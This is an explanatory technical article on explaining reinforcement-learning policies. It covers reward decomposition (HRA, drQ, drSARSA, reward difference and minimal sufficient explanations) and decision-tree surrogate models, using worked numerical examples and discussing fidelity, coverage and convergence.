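# Explaining reinforcement-learning policies by splitting the reward or fitting a surrogate model

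## What an explanation of a learned policy has to show

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers have used it to build game players, robot controllers and software that runs telecom networks. Training gives the agent a policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. In most recent systems, a neural network encodes the policy in a great many numerical weights, and nobody can tell why the agent acted as it did by reading them.

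Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that looks for such reasons. One of its methods, reward decomposition, splits the reward into named parts, such as progress and collisions, and shows how much of each part the agent expects from each action. Another method fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the trained policy's behaviour, so that people can read the surrogate instead of the network. The surrogate is most often a decision tree.

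### Rewards, returns and Q-values

One example is an agent that drives a racing car. At each step, the agent receives a state, which is a list of features: the car's speed, its lane, and the distance to the next obstacle. It then picks an action, such as driving straight on or swerving. The car moves into a new state, determined partly by chance, and the agent receives a number called the reward. Here, the reward is 10 for reaching the finish line and 0 for all other steps.

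The agent aims for a large return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less. A discount factor, γ, sets how much less. With γ = 0.9, a reward on the first step counts in full, one on the second step is multiplied by 0.9, and one on the third by 0.81. A car that earns a reward of 10 for crossing the line on its third step therefore has a return of 8.1, and a car that needs four steps has 7.29.

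The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted future reward from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards, where "expected" means averaged over the possible random outcomes. When people write that an agent "expects" something, they mean only that its learned estimate has that value. The action with the highest Q-value in a state is the greedy action, and an agent that always takes it follows the greedy policy.

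Nobody gives the agent its Q-values; it has to estimate them from experience. The standard method, Q-learning, corrects an estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s and a are the state and the action, r is the reward that followed, s′ is the new state, and α sets the size of the correction. The rule moves the old estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. A similar rule, SARSA (for state, action, reward, state, action), uses the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. The two rules differ because a learning agent sometimes explores by acting at random. Suppose the car enters a state where the best action is worth 9 and the other, driving into the wall, is worth −10, and exploration picks the wall one time in ten. With a discount of 0.9, Q-learning gives the step into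 that state a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. SARSA averages over both actions, which gives 0.9 × (0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 10) = 6.39.

The Q-learning and SARSA figures are both correct, but for different policies. Q-learning estimates the value of the greedy policy, while SARSA estimates the value of the policy that explores. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) points out that engineers usually switch exploration off after training. SARSA's figures then describe a policy that nobody runs, which is a problem for anyone using them as an explanation.

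### Why one number does not explain a choice

Q-values rank actions but don't show the reasons for the ranking. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of a racing agent that may have swerved either to reach the goal sooner or to avoid a crash. The invented figures below show that the total Q-value can completely hide this difference. On the first track, swerving cuts a bend and saves one step. On the second, both routes are equally long, but driving straight has a one-in-ten chance of clipping an obstacle on the second step. Clipping it loses the car 9 points, but the car then drives on, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 9 = 0.81.

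| Track | Action | From the finish | From collisions | Total Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | Swerve | 8.10 | 0 | 8.10 |
| Bend | Straight on | 7.29 | 0 | 7.29 |
| Obstacle | Swerve | 8.10 | 0 | 8.10 |
| Obstacle | Straight on | 8.10 | −0.81 | 7.29 |

The last column shows that the agent prefers to swerve and by how much, and the two columns before it show why. Each named part of the reward is a sub-reward, and each entry in those two columns is a component Q-value, which is the Q-value for one sub-reward alone under the policy that pursues the full reward. The component Q-values in each row add up to the total because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) state the general rule that if the reward is a weighted sum of parts, the Q-value is the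 same weighted sum of the component Q-values. Each part can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state.

The reward in real tasks combines many more than two parts, and the agent ordinarily receives only the sum. Juozapaitis and colleagues mention the video game Dota 2, where the reward for learning agents added up more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth.

### Reading a policy as a tree

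A decision tree is a series of tests on the features of a state. For the car, the first test might check whether an obstacle is less than 30 metres ahead. If not, the tree ends in a leaf with the action "straight on". If so, a second test checks whether the next lane is free, leading to "swerve" if it is and "brake" if it isn't. Each state follows exactly one path to one leaf, so the tree divides the state space into regions and assigns an action to each. The tests along the path serve as the explanation of the output, an approach that *ReasonX* (2026) describes as common to most rule-based explanation methods.

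Researchers train a decision tree to imitate a trained policy by running the policy, recording which action it takes in which state, and treating the record as a classification problem with the state as input and the action as label. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the common basis of surrogate methods. Refinements such as VIPER (2018) change which states the tree learns from.

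Unlike the table of component Q-values, the tree shows the distance at which the car begins to swerve and what the car does when the next lane is occupied. It only hints at why the car swerves. A test on the distance to an obstacle suggests that the car is avoiding a crash, but if the obstacles on this track happen to be at the bends, the same test would also fit a car that swerves to cut the corner.

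Explaining a learned policy involves two separate questions: what the agent expects to gain from an action, and in which states it takes that action. Reward decomposition addresses the first. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained highway-driving agents with separate rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane, and drew a bar for each reward under every action. The bars can show a viewer that an agent changes lanes because the change itself is rewarded, which few people would guess from watching the car. A surrogate model addresses the second question, as does the tool that Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. A user asks in ordinary language when the agent will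 take a certain action, or what it will do under a certain condition, and receives a summary of the conditions found in the agent's recorded behaviour.

### Where the two approaches stand in the field

*TREX* (2026) lists two usual ways to classify explanations. An explanation is local if it covers one decision in one state, and global if it covers the whole policy. It is intrinsic if it comes from the way the agent is built, and post-hoc if a separate method produces it after training. Septon and colleagues class reward decomposition as local and intrinsic, since the agent learns the component Q-values during training and chooses actions by their sum. They add that a local explanation gives no information about the agent's behaviour in other contexts. A decision tree fitted to a finished policy is global and post-hoc.

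These categories overlap somewhat. Any global tree also gives a local explanation, which is the path that one state takes through it. Some researchers train a tree directly as the policy, in which case it is not a surrogate because it imitates no other policy. Others fit a simple model only to the surroundings of one state, which makes it a local surrogate. All surrogates are limited, as Milani and colleagues point out, because they show an approximation rather than the original policy.

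Both approaches are a small part of a large literature. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers, none later than 2024, by what they explain: 176 explain a policy, 90 a single action and 13 a sequence of actions. The first group includes 34 works on surrogates, half of which use decision trees, and another 54 that learn a readable policy from the start. The second group includes methods that justify an action by its expected outcome. Ten of these works use the reward to do so, eight of them by decomposing it. An earlier survey by Milani and colleagues groups the methods differently. It places surrogates with methods that find which features drive an action, and reward decomposition with methods that explain through the training process or the task, so the labels are not very important. The rarity of comparisons between methods is a more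 serious problem. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places fully within the field, 55 compared their explanations with those of another method, and 55 ran a user study.

### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the policy it explains. For readable policies, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a distance between the original policy and the explainable one, without specifying which distance measure to use. They also found no agreed standard for evaluating explanations in this field. A fidelity score therefore means little unless readers know what the researchers compared, and the two approaches covered here require different comparisons.

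Component Q-values predict how much of each sub-reward the policy will collect, and they are faithful if they match what it collects when executed. Juozapaitis and colleagues tested this in a grid world small enough to solve exactly. At successive points in training, they computed the current greedy policy's true component Q-values from the known rules of the environment and averaged the absolute differences between these and the learned values.

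Septon and colleagues argue that reward decomposition is inherently faithful because the agent uses the component Q-values to choose its actions, whereas a method applied afterwards may miss what the agent learned. The components do determine the decision, but their values can still be wrong. Suppose that, for driving straight on, the car on the obstacle track overestimates the finish reward by 0.5 and the collision penalty by the same amount. Its component Q-values are then 8.60 and −1.31, and the total is still 7.29. The car drives exactly as before and wins as often, but the explanation of its driving is wrong, so good performance is not evidence that the components are right.

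A surrogate has fidelity when it acts as the original policy does. The usual measure is action agreement, the share of tested states in which both choose the same action. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines its fidelity score this way. The return a surrogate earns does not measure fidelity. In that work, a decision tree outperformed the policy it had been fitted to. This is welcome in a controller but makes the tree suspect as an explanation, because a tree that really earns more must act differently in some states.

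Action agreement can be perfect even when a reader learns almost nothing from the surrogate. *ReShap* (2026) reports this measure for decision trees and two kinds of regression model, fitted to policies from three training algorithms. For two Atari games, Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner, one of the results is missing because one policy's recorded play contained fewer than two distinct actions, and a logistic regression needs at least two. A decision tree with a single leaf would agree with such a record in every state.

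A single paper can use "fidelity" in both senses. *xSRL* (2024), which explains agents with a graph, reports separate fidelity scores for the agent's actions and for its estimates of risk and task reward. The best score for actions was 63.4 per cent, while the scores for the estimates are errors, where lower is better. The two measures cannot be converted into each other, so a decomposition with small errors cannot be called "more faithful" than a tree with 90 per cent agreement.

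### Coverage

An explanation can be faithful and still cover very little. Coverage is the range of states, actions and questions for which an explanation gives a tested answer. Requiring a test makes this definition stricter than some others in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, finds earlier definitions vague and proposes asking whether an explanation exists for every input or output. By that standard a decision tree has full coverage, because it returns an action for any state, including states absent from the recorded play. But Milani and colleagues note that such a surrogate is based only on the states and actions in its examples and may fail in new situations.

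Terra and colleagues measure the two properties separately. Their method turns textual explanations into rules and drops rare conditions, so some states fit no rule. One score is the share of recorded states that fit no rule, and another compares the actions the rules select with those the policy took. When a state fits no rule, the method uses the action of the nearest condition. A program that has to act can use this action, but for a reader it is a guess at what the policy would do.

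Fidelity also tends to fall as coverage grows, at least when the surrogate has to stay simple. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Understanding surrogate explanations* with a neural network that sorts points in a plane into two classes. They drew circles of different sizes around one point, sampled 2,000 points inside each, and fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs. The regression matched the network better in smaller circles. Its explanation also changed, with the first feature counting in favour of a class in the widest circle and against it in the narrower ones. Decision trees of unlimited size matched the network well in every circle, and were simpler in smaller circles. These were toy classification problems, not policies, but the same trade-off applies to a tree of fixed size that has to imitate an agent in all states at once.

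Reward decomposition, by contrast, explains one state at a time, and each state needs its own set of bars. Within that state it covers every action, including those the agent rejects, so a reader can ask why the car did not drive straight on. However, the estimates for rejected actions are only as good as the agent's experience of them. Juozapaitis and colleagues conclude that the agent must keep exploring during training, even though the explanation needs the values of a policy that does not explore.

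## Learning a separate value for each part of the reward

The racing car's component Q-values added up to its total Q-values. The same holds for any policy, good or bad, provided that the reward itself is a sum. Let R be the sum of the sub-rewards R_c, where c runs over the named parts, and let π be the policy. Then:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σ_c R_c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

= Σ_c E[ Σₜ γᵗ R_c(sₜ, aₜ) ]

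= Σ_c Q_c^π(s, a)

The top line is the definition of a Q-value, and the next writes each reward as the sum of its parts. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages (linearity of expectation), so the sum over parts can move to the front. The expression inside that sum is the component Q-value.

The parts of the reward don't have to be independent. Their values still add up to the total value even if a car that finishes early also crashes more often. But every part must use the same discount factor and the same policy, because all the averages are taken over the same drives.

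If the parts of the reward are weighted, the weights are not included in the component Q-values. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that an engineer can therefore change a weight and recompute the current policy's total Q-value without further learning. The new total doesn't show how the agent would behave if retrained with the new weights, since retraining would produce a different policy.

The sum breaks down if each part is maximised on its own. Suppose an engineer learns the best achievable value of each part separately and adds up the results. Each of those values then belongs to a different policy, and in general:

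Σ_c maxₐ Q_c(s, a) ≥ maxₐ Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Adding up each part's maximum value gives the maximum of the total only if a single action is best for every part. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows that adding up separate maxima overestimates the value of states in which the parts favour different actions. Readers also most need an explanation in these states, because the agent has to give up some of one part of the reward to get more of another.

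### Where the method came from

Researchers split rewards to make agents easier to build long before anyone did so to explain the agents. In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built an agent from subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. A central arbitrator added up the subagents' Q-values and took the action with the highest sum. They found that subagents learning with SARSA produced a globally optimal policy, while subagents learning with Q-learning did not.

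Van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) introduced the Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* to speed up learning. Each part of a reward usually depends on only a few features of the state, so its values are easier to learn than those of the total reward. One test used a grid with five fruits placed among ten possible locations. They gave each location its own output in the network, and HRA clearly outperformed a standard deep Q-network (DQN) of the same shape. HRA also scored above human level on the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man.

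Van Seijen and colleagues knew that HRA's summed values differ from the optimal ones. They called them "generally not consistent", meaning that an agent acting on them need not behave optimally. They accepted this because two very different sets of values can lead to the same behaviour, and one set may be much easier to learn. That is a sensible choice if the goal is a high score, but a bad one if the values will be shown to a reader.

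*Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) used the split reward to explain an agent's behavior. Its software let a programmer label each reward with a type and learned one Q-function per type with a SARSA-style rule. In the paper's example, an agent collects fruit on a grid where lightning strikes at random, with one reward type for each of eight fruits and a ninth for lightning. A year later, Juozapaitis and colleagues, including three of the same researchers, asked which learning rule produces components that a reader can trust. They adapted a 2004 algorithm designed for teams of agents and called the result decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ.

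### Three rules that differ in one action

HRA, drQ and drSARSA (the decomposed form of SARSA) have almost everything in common. Each keeps a separate Q-function for every part and chooses actions by the sum. After each step, each corrects every component:

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [ r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′) − Q_c(s, a) ]

Here r_c is the reward of type c that the agent has just received. The rules differ only in a′, the next action whose value goes into the correction.

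| Rule | Next action a′ used for part c | Policy that the component describes |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | The action with the highest Q_c in s′ | One that pursues part c alone |
| drSARSA | The action the agent actually takes in s′ | The policy that still explores |
| drQ | The action with the highest total in s′ | The greedy policy for the full reward |

Both drSARSA and drQ use the same a′ for every part of the reward, but HRA can use a different a′ for each part. HRA's components therefore no longer share a policy, and the derivation above doesn't apply to them.

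Laroche and colleagues had already proposed drQ's rule, which takes the next action from the total value, in 2017. They called it "empathic" planning and meant it to correct overestimation. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares HRA's rule with that of RD², a 2020 method that also takes the next action from the total.

Van Seijen and colleagues also tried a version of HRA in which every component evaluates an agent that moves at random. Because the components all evaluate the same policy, their values sum exactly to that policy's value for the full reward. This version did best of the HRA variants on the fruit grid, but it would be useless as an explanation because its values describe random movement. An agent that acts on these values can also behave badly. Laroche and colleagues note that it would refuse to cross a bridge, because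 a random walker would probably fall off.

### An example with one state

An invented example shows what each rule does. In a single state, "left" ends the episode with a reward of 5 of type A, and "right" ends it with a reward of 5 of type B. "Wait" gives no reward and returns the agent to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9, and if two actions tie, the agent goes left. The best it can do is leave at once and collect 5.

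Under HRA, the type A component has a value of 5 for left and 0 for right. Its value for waiting is the discounted value of the best type A action afterwards, which is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. The type B component also has a value of 4.5 for waiting, because its best next action is to go right. The total for waiting is 9, against 5 for either exit, so the agent waits. Waiting leaves it in the same state with the same values, so it waits forever and never collects a reward. The total of 9 adds the discounted values of going left and going right, but the agent can't do both in a single run.

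Under drQ, the next action is left, because it has the highest total. Waiting is therefore worth 4.5 of type A and nothing of type B. Since 4.5 is less than 5, the agent leaves.

For drSARSA, suppose the learning agent picks one of its three actions at random one time in ten. After waiting, it usually goes left but occasionally goes right, so waiting has a small value of type B.

| Rule | Waiting: type A | Waiting: type B | Waiting: total | Reward the agent collects |
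|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 4.50 | 4.50 | 9.00 | 0 |
| drSARSA | 4.33 | 0.15 | 4.48 | 5 |
| drQ | 4.50 | 0 | 4.50 | 5 |

The drSARSA agent behaves correctly, but once exploration is off it will never collect the 0.15 of type B reward that its values predict. The error is trivial in this example, but near a cliff, where one random step is disastrous, it can make an agent look over-cautious.

Laroche and colleagues worked out the general case, with rewards r₁ and r₂ in place of the two fives. The HRA agent waits forever if γ(r₁ + r₂) is larger than both r₁ and r₂. With equal rewards, that happens at any discount above 0.5. At 0.4, waiting would be worth 2 + 2 = 4, which is less than 5, so the agent would leave. They call such a state an attractor and add that making the agent's choices more random doesn't remove it.

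They also found attractors in a less artificial setting, the maze game Pac-Boy, where each fruit is worth 1 point and the player loses 10 points for touching either of two ghosts. Each possible fruit location had its own learner. With HRA's rule and a discount of 0.9, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. Lowering the discount to 0.4 gave near-optimal play, but distant rewards then counted for almost nothing, and the agent became unstable when the researchers added noise to the rewards. With the drQ choice of next action, the agent played nearly optimally at 0.9, although it had trouble finishing the last fruits. It also handled noise with a hundred times the variance better than the agent using HRA's rule handled the weaker noise.

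### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Adding up drQ's updates over all the parts gives the ordinary Q-learning update, because the sub-rewards add up to the reward and the values Q_c(s′, a′) add up to the highest total value in s′. The existing convergence proofs for Q-learning therefore apply, so drQ's total converges to the optimal Q-value. Laroche and colleagues gave a short argument for the same conclusion when each learner sees the full state.

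An explanation needs each component to be correct, not just the total, because errors in the components can cancel out. Juozapaitis and colleagues supplied the missing proof that, for every part c, state s and action a, the learned Q_c(s, a) converges with probability 1 to Q_c^π*(s, a). This is the value of that part under π*, the optimal policy for the full reward.

The standard convergence conditions for Q-learning apply. The agent must update every state-action pair infinitely often. The learning rates α must have an infinite sum, but their squares must have a finite sum, as with the series 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In practice, the agent keeps exploring while each new experience changes the estimates less and less.

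Proofs for Q-learning usually rely on a contraction, meaning that each update, on average, brings the whole table closer to the right answer. The components don't seem to have this property early in training, because the target for one component depends on the greedy action, which can change when the other components change. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore needed a new step in their proof, which shows that a contraction does exist after a finite number of updates. When each state has one best action, this happens because the greedy action stops changing once the totals are close to their final values, and each component is then learning the value of a fixed policy.

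The value of each component can depend on how the agent breaks ties between equally good actions. In the one-state example, going right is as good as going left. If the agent broke ties the other way, waiting would be worth 0 in type A reward and 4.5 in type B, which would reverse the explanation without changing the total. When several policies are optimal, the theorem therefore requires a fixed choice among them, because otherwise a component has no single value to converge to.

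The theorem covers only tables, which store a separate number for each part, state and action. Real problems have far too many states for that. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore also describe drDQN, a deep version in which a neural network estimates each component. The agent stores its past steps in a memory and trains on small random batches of them. For each stored step, the network for part c moves towards this target:

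y_c = r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺; θ′_c), where a⁺ is the action a′ with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′; θ′_c)

Here θ′_c is an older copy of the network's weights, which the program refreshes periodically so that the target doesn't shift with every update. If s′ ends the episode, the target is r_c. The networks can share their early layers. Replacing a⁺ with each component's own best action gives a deep HRA, and replacing it with an action sampled from the exploring policy gives a deep drSARSA. None of these deep versions has a proof that its components are correct, because correcting a network's output for one state also changes its outputs for others.

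HRA remained in use after this criticism. Septon and colleagues used it to train the agents for their 2022 study of explanations. They checked that HRA learned the highway task about as well as an agent without the split, but this tests the agent's behaviour and not its components, where HRA's weakness lies. Their argument that reward decomposition is faithful by construction is therefore weaker for their own agents than it would be for drQ. The 2026 survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* presents drQ as its main example of reward decomposition.

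### Cliffworld

Juozapaitis and colleagues compared the deep versions of the three rules in Cliffworld, a small grid whose cells can hold cliffs, a monster, gold bars or treasure. The agent loses 10 points for stepping onto a cliff and gains 10 for gold. The two treasures are worth 1 and 15 points. Reaching a cliff, the monster or a treasure ends the episode. The agent can move in four directions, and a move into the edge of the grid leaves it where it is. The best route runs around and along a range of cliffs to the larger treasure, avoiding the monster.

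Each of the four reward types had its own linear network, which took the agent's cell as input and output a value for each of the four moves. The discount factor was 0.99, and the share of random moves fell from 0.9 to 0.1 during training. The grid was small enough to compute the exact component values, so the researchers compared the learned values with them throughout training.

drDQN and drDSARSA both found the optimal policy, and their average deviation from the exact values fell almost to zero. HRA failed to learn the task and its deviation stayed large. HRA also failed on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing.

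HRA's error is visible in the cell directly below the treasure, where the agent should move up. The HRA agent instead moved right into the wall, and kept doing so until the episode ran out. All three algorithms had similar estimates for the treasure, but only HRA predicted an additional reward of gold for each of the three moves that didn't end the episode. After hitting the wall, an agent could still walk to the gold among the cliffs or step up to the treasure, and HRA counted both rewards. Moving up ends the episode, so HRA credited that move with the treasure only. Hitting the wall is the same as "wait" in the one-state example, and at a discount of 0.99 each wasted step appears to reduce the value by only one per cent.

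The experiment is strong evidence against HRA as a source of explanations, but weaker evidence for drQ over SARSA, since both came close to the exact values. It also provides little evidence about deep networks, because the network it tested was linear and its input only marked the current cell. Such a network has a separate weight for each cell and move, which makes it equivalent to a table. Nobody can run the same check on a large problem, where the exact values are unknown.

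### Agents with a separate actor

HRA and drQ both find the action with the highest value, which is easy when there are only four to compare. A robot that sets the force in each of its joints has infinitely many possible actions, so engineers generally train such robots with actor-critic methods. These use two kinds of network: an actor, which outputs the action, and a critic, which estimates how good it is. The critic's estimates then guide changes to the actor.

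MacGlashan and colleagues show how to split the critic into one output per sub-reward. Each output learns from its own sub-reward by the algorithm's usual rule. The actor's update uses the weighted sum of these outputs and is otherwise unchanged. The next action in every target comes from the actor, so all the outputs estimate values for the same policy.

They applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that also gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices varied. Because the agent maximises this bonus along with the reward, they treated it as an additional component. This plain version did clearly worse than ordinary SAC, and closing the gap required two changes.

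SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because critics tend to overestimate value. Taking the lower estimate separately for each reward component can make the total too low. Suppose one critic estimates 6 for progress and −2 for falling, and the other estimates 4 and 0. Both totals are 4, but taking the lower estimate for each component gives 4 and −2, for a total of 2. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore change SAC to take every component from the critic with the lower total.

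The other change reduces conflicts between the components' updates to the shared network, using an existing method called CAGrad that adjusts each training step to favour the component that would otherwise improve least. With both changes, the split agent scored slightly higher than SAC overall across eight simulated control tasks, though its scores varied more. It did significantly better at walking a two-legged robot over obstacles. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the version without CAGrad did worse than all the others.

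These benchmarks measured the reward the agents earned, not the accuracy of the components. On Lunar Lander, the researchers also compared predictions with actual returns, and most components matched well.

Later work has applied the idea to other algorithms, mostly to improve training. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes an actor-critic method based on HRA for continuous actions, with weights that change during training. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024) used the idea for explanation, splitting a team's value into a double sum over agents and sub-rewards. Their networks have shared layers with one output per sub-reward, to limit the computation needed. VDN, one of the algorithms they modified, adds up its agents' values,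 but QMIX, another, can combine them in other ways, so a plain double sum need not hold for it.

Critics with several outputs are now common in systems trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and similar methods. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses one output per reward component to train robots. *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) uses four outputs, which cover energy, delay, loss of meaning in transmission and the risk of rare bad outcomes. Splitting the critic can complicate training, but it can also help. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), which trains image generators on several rewards at once, separate outputs beat a single shared one on every reward.

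These critics explain less than a split Q-function does because they estimate the value of a state, not of each action in it. To judge an action, the program compares what followed it with the value of the state it started from. This gives a figure per component only for the action the agent took, so it cannot explain why the robot did not do something else. MacGlashan and colleagues note another weakness: in methods that improve the actor using measured returns, the critic's components are less closely connected to the actor's decisions.

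### Splitting the value of a finished policy

Many agents have learned from the summed reward alone. Their component Q-values can still be computed after training, because the derivation at the start of this section holds for any fixed policy.

With a simulator, an engineer can place the agent in state s, force action a, let the policy act from then on, and record the discounted sum of each sub-reward. Averaging these sums over many runs gives the component Q-values. Without a simulator, the engineer can train the components on recorded steps, setting a′ to the action the frozen policy would choose. The records must then include actions the policy normally avoids, or the values for rejected actions will be guesses. Both methods require calculating each sub-reward separately.

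*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automates the simulator approach. Its system answers questions about a trained agent, here a SAC controller that keeps connected water tanks at the right levels. A language model rewrites the code of the original reward function to return each part separately. The system then simulates what follows an action and splits the resulting reward by part and by time step, which shows the user when each reward should arrive. The agent needs no retraining. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the agent's value estimator to predict its next N rewards, which splits the value by time.

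Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator isn't always available. Their approach follows earlier work that simulated only the most probable future, which can mislead when chance matters. The racing car on the obstacle track had a one-in-ten chance of a collision if it drove straight. In the most probable run it hits nothing, so the collision penalty would come out as 0 instead of −0.81 and would no longer explain why the car swerves. Averaging over many runs avoids this problem.

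Even a perfect evaluation shows the rewards a policy will collect, which may differ from those the agent had learned to expect. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, trained a blackjack player on a small, fixed set of recorded play. Its learned values put too much weight on going bust, so it stopped taking cards too early. Simulating the player's games shows how they turn out, but doesn't reveal the excess weight that made it stop early. If the learned values are wrong enough, an evaluation may even favour an action that the agent rejected, which helps to find the mistake but doesn't explain why the agent made it.

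Yau and colleagues also prove that the agent's expectations can't, in general, be recovered from its Q-values afterwards. Their counterexample is a short maze in which two routes both lead to a reward of 2. The value at the start is 2 either way, so it doesn't show which route the agent expected to take.

Their remedy is for the agent to learn a "belief map" alongside each Q-value during training. The map holds the discounted number of times the agent expects to visit each state and take each action there. Each update to the map uses the same next action as the update to the Q-value. If the Q-values and maps are stored in tables and all start at zero, multiplying each entry of the map by the reward for that state and action, then adding up the results, gives exactly the learned Q-value.

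Yau and colleagues describe their method as complementary to reward decomposition. Multiplying the map by a single sub-reward gives the component Q-value that drQ would have learned from the same experience. If an agent has kept such a map, researchers can therefore split its reward after training, in ways nobody had thought of beforehand, and the parts will reflect what the agent learned. The full map is large, because each state and action needs its own map of all the others. With deep networks, the match is no longer exact because the networks start from random weights.

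## Explaining a choice by comparing the parts of the reward

Component Q-values show what an agent expects from each action, but a question about a choice normally involves two actions: why did the car swerve instead of driving straight on? Erwig and colleagues therefore subtract one action's component Q-values from the other's. They call the result a reward difference explanation (RDX). For a state s and two actions a₁ and a₂, it contains one difference for each sub-reward c:

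Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for choosing a₁, and a negative one is a reason for choosing a₂. The differences add up to the gap between the two total Q-values, so they account for the whole preference.

Any value the two actions share cancels out in the RDX. On both of the racing car's tracks, swerving is worth 0.81 more than driving straight. On the bend, the RDX is +0.81 for the finish and 0 for collisions. On the obstacle track, it is 0 for the finish, which is worth 8.10 under either action, and +0.81 for collisions. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), which reports a user study, describes the alternative of drawing a separate set of bars for each action, but this leaves the subtraction to the viewer.

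### The courier robot

An invented courier robot has a parcel to deliver and a low battery. It can recharge first or deliver at once. Its reward consists of five penalties, and recharging has the higher total Q-value:

| Sub-reward | Recharge first | Deliver at once | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running flat | −1.0 | −5.0 | +4.0 |
| Collision | −2.0 | −5.0 | +3.0 |
| Wear | −2.0 | −3.0 | +1.0 |
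| Lateness | −6.5 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Energy cost | −2.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | −14.0 | −17.0 | +3.0 |

The last column is the RDX. Five differences are easy to read, but a reward with twenty parts would have twenty. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) keeps only the reasons needed to explain the choice. Erwig and colleagues included only reasons in favour of the preferred action. A year later, Juozapaitis and colleagues added the drawbacks that make those reasons necessary.

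The calculation starts with the disadvantage d, which is the total size of all the reasons against the preferred action:

d = Σ |Δ_c|, over every c with Δ_c < 0

For the robot, d = 4.5 + 0.5 = 5. The positive part of the explanation, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of reasons that outweighs d:

MSX⁺ = the smallest set M with Σ Δ_c > d, over every c in M

Running flat counts for 4, which is too little because the total must exceed d, which is 5. Adding collision, which counts for 3, brings the total to 7, which is enough. Wear can't replace collision because it counts for only 1, which would bring the total to exactly 5.

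The just-insufficient advantage v is what remains of MSX⁺ without its smallest reason:

v = Σ Δ_c − min Δ_c, over every c in MSX⁺

Here v = 7 − 3 = 4. The negative part, MSX⁻, is the smallest set of drawbacks that outweighs v:

MSX⁻ = the smallest set M with Σ (−Δ_c) > v, over every c in M

Lateness alone counts for 4.5, so it is the only member. If the drawbacks outweigh what is left of MSX⁺ after removing its smallest reason, they also outweigh what is left after removing a larger one instead. So one comparison is enough to show that the robot needs both reasons.

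The owner learns that the robot recharges first because it expects smaller penalties for running flat and for collisions. Together, these two advantages outweigh all the drawbacks of recharging, but neither would be enough alone because the robot also expects to deliver the parcel later. The owner learns nothing about wear, energy cost or how narrow the choice was.

### Finding the smallest set

A program can find MSX⁺ without trying every combination of reasons. It sorts the positive reasons by size and adds them to the set, largest first, until their total exceeds d. This greedy method always finds a smallest set, because no k reasons can add up to more than the k largest. The program then finds MSX⁻ from the drawbacks in the same way.

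Several sets of the same size may outweigh d. Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer the one with the largest total, which is also the one the greedy method finds. If some reasons are equal, the totals can tie, and the program then chooses by lexicographic order. For example, if wear also counted for +3, either wear or collision could join running flat. The program would pick collision because it comes first alphabetically, and the owner would not learn that wear mattered just as much.

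In a close decision, the MSX may be no shorter than the RDX. If lateness were −7 instead of −4.5, d would be 7.5, and MSX⁺ would need all three positive differences, which total 8. Without wear, they total 7, and MSX⁻ must exceed that amount. Lateness alone only equals 7, so MSX⁻ would also have to include energy cost, and the MSX would contain all five differences.

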